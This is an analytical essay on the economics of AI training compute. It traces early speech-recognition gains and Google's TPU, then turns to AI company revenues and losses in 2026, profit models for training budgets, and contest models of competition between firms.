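A researcher deciding whether to do a larger training run in 2015 didn't have these formulas. The most visible evidence was the ImageNet contest, where the winning error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. But the winners used new network designs as well as more computation. In 2014 Google's GoogLeNet beat VGG, which had an error rate of 7.3%, although VGG needed about ten times as much arithmetic per image. Anyone looking only at that year's results could have concluded that design mattered more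 than computation.

Some evidence went against this expectation. In an experiment with 100 million Flickr photographs, which Sun and colleagues discuss, performance levelled off as the dataset grew. They suspected that the causes were noisier labels and, above all, networks that were too small, since the experiment had used AlexNet and VGG. They offered this explanation only in 2017, after trying larger networks.

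The best measurement from these years comes from speech recognition. In December 2015, Dario Amodei and colleagues at Baidu reported in *Deep Speech 2* that the error rate fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data. They tested this with 120 to 12,000 hours of speech. Training the same network on a hundred times as much data, with the same number of passes, takes a hundred times as much computation, so a speech laboratory had measured evidence to justify an increase of that size.

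Image researchers had much less evidence that more computation would help. AlexNet's experiments varied network width by a factor of about two and the amount of data by a factor of 12, while the average training compute of notable models grew by a factor of nearly 400 between 2012 and 2016. Most of that growth must therefore have been based on extrapolation.

This hardly mattered for small runs. When the hardware cost a few thousand dollars, a laboratory could try a network ten times as large and see whether it worked, which was cheaper than developing a theory first. Companies risked much more money on the very large runs they began in late 2015, two years before Hestness and colleagues published their power laws and more than four years before Kaplan and colleagues related loss to compute.

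## What did companies expect to earn from neural networks?

Companies published almost none of their internal forecasts from 2012 to 2015, so outsiders don't know what they expected to earn from larger training runs. The best evidence is what they launched and bought. By 2012, neural networks had made speech recognition much more accurate in products that people already used. In 2013, Google expected so much demand for neural networks that it started to design its own chip. There is much less evidence of actual profits. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was still spending more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

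### Gains in speech recognition

Companies had measured gains from neural networks in speech recognition before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Speech recognisers then had two main parts. A Gaussian mixture model estimated which speech sound best matched each short slice of audio, and a hidden Markov model handled the order and timing of the sounds. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the first part with a deep neural network and kept the second. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarises the four groups' results.

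| Task | Hours of training speech | Errors with the old method | Errors with a neural network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

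The gains varied a lot, but the neural network outperformed the old system on every task, including Google's, where the old system was trained on far more speech. On telephone conversations, the network needed 309 hours of speech to match a more elaborate system of the old kind trained on 2,000 hours. Needing less speech matters to a company because somebody has to transcribe it.

Microsoft and Google both put the method into use within months. Microsoft announced its version on June 14, 2012, in the post *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012). Google followed with Jelly Bean, a new release of its Android phone software. On August 6, Vanhoucke (2012) told users in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* that they were probably already talking to a neural network, and that it had cut errors by over 20%.

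Google's figure for the improvement in voice recognition rose over the years. ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013) gives about 25%. In January 2017, Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, said errors had fallen by more than 30% since 2012 (VentureBeat, 2017). The 2017 figure presumably includes years of further work, so the first network alone probably accounts for 20% to 25%.

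None of these figures is an amount of money. Google did not charge people for talking to their phones, so any return had to come from people using its phones and search engine more. Vincent Vanhoucke, who helped lead the work, thought this was already happening, and told reporters in early 2013 that the better speech recogniser "really is changing the way that people behave."

### Three minutes of voice search a day

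If people talked to their phones more, Google would need many more computers. Its engineers had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006 but had always decided against them. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that only a few applications could have used such chips, and Google could run those on spare servers "virtually for free".

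A 2013 projection changed minds at Google. If people used voice search for three minutes a day and Google recognised their speech with deep neural networks, its data centres would have to double in size. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on "bold-but-still-plausible" assumptions about how much more people would use a more accurate recogniser. Even if Google could afford the computers, it would have needed time to pour concrete and arrange contracts with wind farms. Dean also describes speech as "just the tip of the iceberg" among the products that could use neural networks.

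Google has not published the calculation, but other figures from the time show why the result was plausible. A neural network uses nearly all its weights on every slice of audio, which made it potentially much slower than the old method. According to Hinton and colleagues, an ordinary processor needed 1.6 seconds to recognise one second of speech. Rounding the weights to 8 bits and using faster instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds. Suppose 100 million people each talk for three minutes a day. That is 18 billion seconds of speech, which would take

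18 billion × 0.21 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 44,000 processors

running day and night. Without the faster method, it would take about 333,000. The real requirement would be higher, because people don't spread their questions evenly over 24 hours. Google disclosed neither the number of users it assumed nor the number of servers it had, so outsiders cannot check whether its computers would really have had to double.

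The projection shows how quickly the marginal cost of a neural network, here the cost of recognising one more second of speech, could change. While Google had idle servers, that cost was close to zero. Once voice search filled them, every additional second would require new servers, buildings and electricity. A training run, by contrast, costs the same whether the finished network serves a thousand people or a billion.

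Inference drove Google's demand for hardware in 2013. Google designed its new Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) only for inference, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. It was considering whether to double its data centres, so a few million dollars for GPUs would have been a small expense by comparison. This helps to explain why larger training runs were easy to approve.

However, the projection estimated a cost, not revenue. It shows that Google expected people to use neural networks heavily, which is weaker evidence than a forecast of profits. Google also told the story only in 2017 and later, when it had a successful chip to explain, and its accounts differ on the date. *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip* (Jouppi, 2017) dates the start of the problem to about 2011. Still, Google did build the chip, which is good evidence that the concern was real.

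### A chip built to answer users

Google's engineers had to quickly cut the cost of inference to a tenth of what it was on a GPU. They designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months while still hiring the team, according to *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017). The chip entered service in 2015.

The chip does little besides multiply matrices. It has a grid of 256 by 256 small calculators, each of which does one multiplication and one addition per tick of a clock that ticks 700 million times a second:

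65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The chip can fit so many calculators because they work with 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying two of these takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. Eight-bit numbers are usually precise enough to run a trained network, but nearly everyone still used floating point for training, where many tiny changes to the weights have to add up.

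The TPU was also better at answering users quickly. GPUs work most efficiently on large batches. A training program can assemble these at any time, but a product has to wait for enough requests to arrive. The developers of one Google network wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. At roughly that limit, one of the two processors on Nvidia's K80 card could handle about 13,500 requests a second, 37% of what it could do without a limit, while the TPU handled 225,000. Across Google's actual mix of work, the TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU and 29 times as fast as a CPU.

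It is impossible to say how much money this saved because Jouppi and colleagues withheld what Google paid for its chips "for business reasons". They used electricity as a stand-in for cost, and found that a server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with K80s, which suggests that Google met its goal.

The first TPU could not train neural networks, so it did not directly contribute to the growth in training compute. Later TPUs could train them. Dean describes a system of 1,024 linked TPUs with a peak speed of more than 100 petaFLOP per second. At that speed, the arithmetic in AlexNet's training would take less than five seconds. The TPU programme began out of concern about the cost of answering users, but it later provided hardware for much larger training runs.

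### Which products used neural networks?

By 2016 Google was using neural networks for much more than speech. Jouppi and colleagues list six networks, two of each of the three main types, that made up 95% of the TPUs' work in July 2016.

| Type of network | Share of deployed TPUs | Weights in the two networks | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron connects to every input | 61% | 5 million and 20 million | RankBrain, which helps to rank search results |
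| LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step | 29% | 34 million and 52 million | Part of Google Translate |
| Convolutional network | 5% | 8 million and 100 million | Inception, for images, and AlphaGo |

The paper does not give RankBrain's type, but RankBrain is presumably one of the perceptrons. Image recognition had made deep learning famous, yet convolutional networks accounted for only 5% of the chips' work. Jouppi and colleagues complained that chip designers had neglected the other types, perhaps because convolutional networks were so prominent in contests. All nine papers on neural-network hardware at a leading conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any other kind.

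Search was probably the most valuable of these uses, because Google makes most of its money from advertisements next to search results. By April 2017, according to Jouppi, TPUs were involved in every search query. A small improvement in ranking could then affect an enormous number of searches, although Google has not published how much revenue it gained. The table doesn't show whether people started using voice search as Google had projected, because the paper leaves two of the six networks unnamed.

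Five of the six networks had fewer weights than AlexNet, which was by then four years old. Google had good reason to keep them small, since each extra weight makes every answer slower and more expensive. Demand for inference made it more valuable to train a more accurate network, but it also discouraged companies from using very large ones.

Commercial motives explain some of the largest training runs of the time better than others. Google's 2016 translation system required one of these runs and improved a service with a huge number of users. AlphaGo, a Go program, had no customers, so Google must have paid for it in the hope of something less direct than sales.

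### Why universities fell behind

A company can spread the cost of training a neural network over everyone who uses it. A $1 million training run costs one cent per user on a service with 100 million users, and advertising or sales can easily bring in that much. A university laboratory that trains the same network for a research paper has to pay the full $1 million from its budget.

Products also supplied companies with data. Google trained its 2012 speech network on 5,870 hours of speech that its existing recogniser had matched to words. The standard collection of telephone conversations, which university researchers could also use, had 309 hours. Google also already had data centres with spare capacity when it ran experiments on 1,000 of its own machines.

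These advantages mattered little while a good experiment needed one or two gaming cards. AlexNet came from a university, and in 2013 Stanford matched Google's billion-weight network with about $20,000 of hardware. Later, the largest runs needed hundreds of GPUs and engineers to connect them, which made the advantages much more important.

*The growing influence of industry in AI research*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By then, industry models had on average 29 times as many parameters as university models. The gap in training compute was probably wider still, because developers usually train larger models on more data. Companies were also hiring many of the universities' researchers, so money for computers only partly explains industry's lead.

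### Did firms that invested in AI do better?

Two studies compare firms that invested more in AI with firms that invested less. Firms rarely report what they spend on AI, so both studies count employees with AI skills instead.

*Engineering Value* (Rock, 2019) used the skills people list on LinkedIn to study how firms fared after November 2015, when Google unexpectedly made TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, free. The release made deep learning easier to learn and use, so it should have helped firms that were ready to use it. Firms with more AI skills gained market value afterward, but Rock found no sign that they were earning more revenue from their existing staff and equipment at the time. Investors were paying for returns they expected, and they could have been wrong.

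*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, used employees' résumés to track AI workers at listed American firms from 2010 to 2018. A firm whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's had roughly 20% higher sales growth over the period. The growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated among firms that were already large. The study found no clear gain in productivity.

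A growing firm can afford more AI specialists, so growth might cause the hiring rather than result from it. Babina and colleagues therefore compared firms by their earlier hiring links with universities that happened to be strong in AI. Firms with these links could recruit AI graduates more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. The result held, though the method fails if those universities helped the firms in other ways.

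The two studies are evidence that investors valued AI skills by 2015 and that firms which acquired those skills tended to grow, but neither measures what a larger training run earned. Both count skills in machine learning generally, including many methods that need little computation, and the main results of Babina and colleagues leave out technology companies, which did most of the large training runs.

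### From selling better products to selling models

The accounts of companies that sell AI models directly are more informative, because almost all their revenue and computation relate to those models. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024 from figures the company had shown investors, and Anthropic's spending in 2025 from press reports.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
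| Computation for inference | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Revenue left after inference | $1.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Computation for research and training | $5 billion | $4.1 billion |

Both companies earned more from answering users than the computation for the answers cost, but far too little to cover research and training. OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on computation for research and training as on inference, so most of its spending on computation went toward models it hoped to sell later. In 2013, by contrast, Google had worried mainly about inference.

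Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about $500 million, or 10%, of OpenAI's spending on research and training computation in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. The $1.9 billion left after inference costs would have paid for the final runs almost four times over, but would not have covered the research behind them. These figures are rough because they include projections for the last months of each year, and OpenAI's inference costs leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

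Whether such a business is profitable depends on how training costs are counted. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both report their profitability with and without them. SiliconANGLE argues that training is part of the cost of the goods they sell. This doesn't quite hold for a single model, which costs the same to train however many people use it. But if customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, a company has to keep paying for new training runs to keep its revenue, and leaving out those costs makes the business look more profitable than it is.

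### Revenues and losses in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue and losses have both grown greatly since 2024. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). New models, lower prices and demand from businesses contributed to the increase in revenue.

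OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Relative to revenue, the loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar. The $10.9 billion figure excludes $2.6 billion in shares given to employees, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

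Growth then seems to have stalled. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a year's revenue estimated from recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI had also committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company was on course to use up $45 billion in cash over the year and had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

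Two months are too few to establish a trend. Outsiders should also treat annualized revenue with care, because companies calculate it in different ways and OpenAI's figure for October was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before.

Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), while it spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure. Comparing the two companies' revenues somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Still, these figures are evidence that a company can earn considerably more than it spends on computation, even while that spending quadruples every year.

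Investors' expectations diverged in the same way. On December 4, when news of OpenAI's flat revenue spread, shares in Nvidia fell 8% and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12%. OpenAI was not the only cause, since Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares hardly moved. The company had raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

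Demand for inference is clearly high, but heavy use is weak evidence of eventual profit when prices don't cover a company's full costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens from AI models was growing much faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a case of the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Google similarly expected in 2013 that better speech recognition would make people talk to their phones more.

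The companies that build the data centres pay much of the cost. Axios put the largest companies' capital expenditure for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of it for future capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on their savings to keep building at this rate.

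## When does it pay a company to train a larger model?

A company profits from spending another dollar on training as long as that dollar adds more than a dollar to what the model will earn. Cheaper chips make more computation worth buying, but they also lower the cost of any given training run, so the company's total budget may rise or fall depending on how quickly the model's value grows with training compute. A larger market, by contrast, raises the most profitable budget in every case below.

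### A simple model of training spending

The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real company. A company chooses training compute C at a price of p per FLOP. The finished model is worth V to the company over its lifetime, and V grows with C:

profit = V − p × C

Profit is highest where the slope of V equals p, which means that one more FLOP adds exactly its price to V. Let S be the size of the market. V could have several shapes.

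It might level off as it approaches a ceiling of S:

V = S × (1 − k × C^(−a))

Here k × C^(−a) is the share of the market's value that the model still misses. V has this shape if a model's value falls in proportion to its loss, because excess loss shrinks as a power of training compute. Setting the slope equal to the price gives

a × k × S × C^(−a−1) = p

C = (a × k × S ÷ p)^(1/(1+a))

spending = p × C = (a × k × S)^(1/(1+a)) × p^(a/(1+a))

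The price has a small positive exponent in the last line, so spending falls slightly when chips get cheaper. If a = 0.1, halving the price multiplies compute by 1.88 and cuts spending by about 6%. This value of a lies between the exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 from the scaling-law papers.

Multiplying both sides of the first equation by C shows why. Spending then equals a times the value that the model still misses. Suppose S is $100 million and the best affordable model captures half of it. The company should spend a tenth of the missing $50 million, or $5 million. If the price of computation halves, the company trains a better model that misses only $47 million, so the best budget falls to $4.7 million.

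Value might instead rise by the same amount each time compute doubles:

V = S × b × ln C

The slope is S × b ÷ C. Setting it equal to the price, p, gives p × C = S × b. The company's spending, p × C, therefore doesn't depend on what chips cost.

Finally, value might grow as a power of compute, with b between 0 and 1:

V = S × C^b

spending = (b × S)^(1/(1−b)) × p^(−b/(1−b))

The price now has a negative exponent, so cheaper chips increase spending. With b = 0.5, halving the price quadruples the compute the company buys and doubles its spending. If b were above 1, there would be no best budget, and the company would do better to keep spending until it ran out of money or chips.

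| Value of the model | Compute if the price halves | Spending if the price halves | Spending if the market grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (a = 0.1) | 1.88 times | down 6% | 8 times |
| Logarithm of compute | 2 times | unchanged | 10 times |
| Power of compute (b = 0.5) | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times |

Scaling laws cannot tell a company which row applies to it, because they predict loss and not revenue.

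### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of computers that can do either AI inference or cryptocurrency mining, explains that total spending stays the same when the price changes if the elasticity is one, and rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above one. In the illustration, the elasticity is 0.91 when value levels off as compute grows, 1 when value is logarithmic in compute, and 2 when value is a power of compute with exponent b = 0.5.

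Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. For cheaper chips alone to explain this growth in spending in a market of constant size, b would have to be about 0.76 and the elasticity about 4. Ten times as much compute would then have to make a model nearly six times as valuable.

There seems to be no published estimate of the elasticity for training compute. The closest evidence is about inference. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Better models cost more, which would distort a comparison across models, so the paper compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A 1% lower price went with 1.11% more tokens.

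This figure overstates how much the whole market responds. Some of the extra tokens come from customers who switch from a more expensive host, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the host, partly on price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that cheaper tokens probably don't raise total spending in the short run, though they might after firms have had time to find new uses. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that demand is inelastic overall, but that some very cheap and fast models attracted a lot of new use.

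Use of the marketplace has nevertheless grown almost 14,000-fold. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports an increase from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The average price paid fell by only 17% a year, but the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, or about 27-fold over the whole period. With an elasticity of 1.11, even a 27-fold fall in price would increase use only about 40-fold. Most of the growth must have come from other causes, such as new applications and developers joining OpenRouter. In the simple model, these are increases in S.

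### What could have changed around 2012?

Spending per training run was roughly constant before 2010, which fits the logarithmic case. But a laboratory with a fixed research grant would also have kept its spending roughly constant, so this trend is weak evidence about V.

Switching to neural networks could have changed the shape of V. If a method stops improving after a certain amount of computation, cheaper chips only reduce the cost of training. This may be another reason why faster chips did not lead to vastly larger support-vector machines. Researchers came to expect that a neural network would keep improving with ten times the compute, and then with ten times more. Their evidence was thin, but companies act on the value they expect, so this expectation gave larger runs a value they had lacked before.

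Companies also had a much larger S than universities because they had many users. If value levels off with a = 0.1, spending 1,000 times as much requires a market about 2,000 times as large. A feature of Google's search engine could plausibly have a market that much larger than a student's contest entry.

Cheap GPUs could still have mattered a great deal, because they affect whether a company or laboratory starts a project. A project has fixed costs, such as salaries, and goes ahead only if the profit from training covers them. In the $100 million example, the profit before fixed costs is $45 million. A tenfold fall in the price of computation, the low end of what GPUs offered, raises that profit to about $55 million and lowers the best training budget from $5 million to $4.1 million. More projects therefore go ahead, although each spends less on computation.

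### How much of the value does the company keep?

S counts only the money that reaches the company, which may be a small part of what a model is worth to everyone. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, gives the example of a model that helps to develop a successful drug. The model's developer might earn only ordinary usage fees, or it might also receive royalties or own part of the business. Royalties or part ownership would justify a much larger training run for the same model.

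Peterson also calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their valuations when they raised money in spring 2026 ($852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic). The answer depends heavily on the discount rate (the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking risk) and on the share of revenue the companies eventually keep as cash.

| | OpenAI's revenue needed in year ten | Anthropic's revenue needed in year ten |
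|---|---|---|
| 15% discount rate, 25% of revenue left as cash | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% of revenue left as cash | $347 billion | $386 billion |

In the more demanding case, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. Investors who agree about everything a company has done so far can therefore still differ by a factor of almost four on the revenue it needs.

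A single model has to earn its money much sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. Developers usually withdraw a model after sixteen months. But OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the typical model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start.

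Training a model is therefore partly a bet that the market will keep growing. If slower growth halved S, the best training budget would fall by 47% where value levels off, and by more where it is a power of compute. But a developer also learns from a training run how to build the next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries forward loses 40% to 50% of its value a year, far less than the model itself loses.

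### Hao and Merrill's model

The shape of V in the simple model is an assumption. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) derive a shape from customers' behaviour and then compare the result with actual trends. They consider a company that is the only seller of a language model and chooses how many parameters the model has (n), how many tokens to train it on (d) and how many tokens to sell.

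Each potential customer has a quality threshold and pays for the model only if it is at least that good. Better models therefore bring in more customers, at a rate that depends on a number called γ (gamma). The model's appeal, f, depends on its quality q:

f = (1 − q^(−γ)) ÷ γ, or f = ln q if γ is zero

At γ = −1, appeal rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same amount, and above zero appeal levels off. The three value functions in the simple model correspond to these cases. The price then follows from

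price per token = ω × f − δ × tokens sold

where ω and δ are constants that describe the market. A better model can sell for more, but the company has to lower its price to sell more tokens.

Quality depends on model size and data together:

q = the smaller of A × n^α and B × d^β

A and B measure how good the training methods are, and α and β are both about 0.3. A model improves only if both its size and the amount of training text increase, so a sensible company increases them together. This simplifies the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, in which more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

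With E as the number of FLOP a dollar buys, training costs 6nd ÷ E dollars and each token sold costs 2n ÷ E. Hao and Merrill first find the most profitable number of tokens to sell for any given model, then match the data to the model's size, which leaves only n to choose. Their main theorem puts an upper limit on how fast the best training budget can grow as chips improve:

training spending grows no faster than E^((1 − αγ)/(1 + αγ))

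With α = 0.3, the exponent is 1 when γ = 0 and 1.86 when γ = −1. If a dollar buys twice as much computation, the best budget therefore grows by a factor of at most 2 when γ = 0 and at most 3.6 when γ = −1.

The real response can be much smaller than the limit. If we leave out the cost of inference and solve the profit formula directly, revenue at γ = −1 grows as training compute to the power of 0.3, which is the power case of the simple model with b = 0.3. Doubling the computation per dollar then raises spending by 35%, far less than the limit of 3.6 times. At γ = 0, spending grows only with the logarithm of quality, so it hardly responds. Hao and Merrill expect that better proofs could lower their limits.

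If a company has already used all the text it can get, the amount of text determines the best model size. Cheaper chips then make that model cheaper to train but don't justify a larger one. If a dollar buys twice as much computation, the training run costs half as much.

### Is spending growing too fast to be profitable?

Hao and Merrill took three growth rates from Epoch AI in May 2026. Training compute was growing by a factor of 5 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.37, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Their formulas limit profitable growth in training compute to a factor of 4.11 a year at γ = 0 and 7.59 at γ = −1. They concluded that the actual growth is too fast to be profitable at γ = 0 but could be profitable if γ is about −0.77 or lower.

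However, the limits are in dollars, while the factor of 5 counts operations. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of only 3.5 a year, which is below the limit of 4.11. The comparison therefore no longer shows that companies are spending too much at γ = 0, and the break-even value of γ moves from −0.77 to about −0.60. Converting the limit into operations gives the same result, since 4.11 × 1.37 is about 5.6, which is above 5. But growth below an upper limit isn't necessarily profitable, so the corrected comparison doesn't show that companies are spending the right amount.

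The paper overstates the gain from better training methods, which causes a larger error in the other direction. Suppose better methods let a company reach the same quality with a third of the compute. Hao and Merrill represent this by multiplying both A and B by the square root of 3, which makes a model of the same size 73% better each year. But in their formula, tripling the compute multiplies quality by only 3^0.15, an 18% improvement. Using 18% instead lowers both limits a great deal.

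| Yearly growth | Limit at γ = 0 | Limit at γ = −1 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Hao and Merrill published it | 4.1 times | 7.6 times | 5 times (operations) |
| Compared in dollars | 4.1 times | 8.6 times | 3.5 times (cost) |
| With better methods also corrected | 1.9 times | 2.9 times | 3.5 times (cost) |

(The published limit of 7.6 seems to be a slip in arithmetic, since the formula gives 8.6.)

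After both corrections, costs are growing slightly faster than the model allows even at γ = −1, the most generous value Hao and Merrill consider. With the newer estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the limit at γ = −1 is 3.4, too close to the cost growth of 3.5 to prove anything. The direct solution without inference costs allows less growth, about 1.8 times a year with the original figures.

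The calculation holds the size of the market constant, so it doesn't show that companies are making a mistake. If the market also grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, the best budget at γ = −1 would grow 3.5 times a year. OpenAI's revenue has recently almost tripled each year, although some of that growth comes from better models, which the formula already includes. If value levels off instead, as in the first case of the simple model, the market would have to grow more than fourfold a year. Whether the current pace of spending makes sense therefore depends more on how fast the market grows than on how fast chips improve.

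A shortage of text need not make the spending unprofitable. The best budget grows with the square of the amount of data, so a data supply that grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year would be enough to justify current growth in costs. Hao and Merrill write that current growth clearly exceeds what is profitable if training runs have used up the available data, which is true if the supply is fixed.

The assumption of a single seller is harder to correct for. Competitors could force a company to lower its prices, which would make a large training run less profitable, or to train a larger model to keep its customers. Hao and Merrill also exclude values of γ below −1, at which each improvement in quality would be worth more than the one before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something similar in 2025 when he argued that the value of greater intelligence rises so steeply that exponential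 growth in investment need not stop soon. He has an obvious interest in investors believing this, but no measurement rules it out.

### Which parts of the calculation has nobody measured?

To use a model like this, a company would need to know how compute affects capability and how capability affects revenue. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected the available evidence on both while studying whether AI could speed up its own development.

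| Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training compute on capability | Ten times the compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Capability on economic output | Little direct evidence |
| Capability on a developer's budget | No credible estimate |
| Capability on research effort | Almost no evidence beyond surveys and tests |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI models | No data |

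A company can forecast roughly how much better a larger model will be, because the effect of compute on capability is well measured, but it has no comparable way to forecast how much more the model will earn. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

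Some of a model's value may never appear in sales, because its developer uses the model for its own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could accelerate without more compute or staff if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate, based on what Anthropic's staff said about their own productivity, is 9% per point since early 2025, and they think even that is too high. But they think the effect is getting stronger, which would make a larger training run worth more to its developer even if customers paid no more for the model.

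Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' spending depends mostly on investors' expectations and much less on current revenue. They add that nobody has a good estimate of how much more money investors will provide when a model improves. A company may therefore train a larger model partly because it expects a better model to help it raise money, long before it knows whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

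## Did competition make companies spend more?

Competition clearly raised what companies paid for AI researchers from late 2012 onwards, but it is much harder to show that it raised their spending on computation. The first good direct evidence is an internal Microsoft email from 2019, when training compute had already been growing fast for about nine years.

Companies in the same business can all spend more at once without reacting to each other. Rivalry raises a company's spending only if it spends more than it would have without rivals, and nobody can observe that amount.

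### A contest for a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of how rivalry affects spending. Several companies compete for a prize worth W, such as the profits from leading a new market. Each spends money that it won't get back, win or lose, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a company spends x and its rivals together spend y, then

expected profit = W × x ÷ (x + y) − x

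The company should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings:

W × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1

If there are n identical companies, the rivals' spending y is (n − 1) × x, and the total is n × x. Substituting these gives

W × (n − 1) × x ÷ (n × x)² = 1

x = (n − 1) × W ÷ n²

For a prize of $100 million, the results are:

| Companies | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
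|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost $100 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $22.2 million | $66.7 million | $11.1 million |
| 4 | $18.8 million | $75 million | $6.3 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

In this model, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and four spend three quarters of it. Total spending rises with every new rival, but each company spends the most when it has only one rival. Because training compute is measured for one company's run at a time, the largest run in the model grows when a second company enters and shrinks when a fifth does.

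The model also explains a jump in spending better than it explains steady growth. With the same prize and the same rivals, companies would spend the same amount every year. The cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. Rivalry could explain that growth only if the prize grew about that fast too, and then the growing prize would explain most of the increase.

A company without rivals spends almost nothing in this model because it gets the prize anyway. A real company would still train models, since a better one can attract more users or cut costs. The model can also understate the effect of rivalry. If the odds depend on the square of each company's spending, so that a small lead in spending raises the chance of winning by more, two rivals spend $50 million each, and their combined spending equals the value of the prize. But if the loser can copy the winner's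 method from a published paper, winning is worth less and both should spend less.

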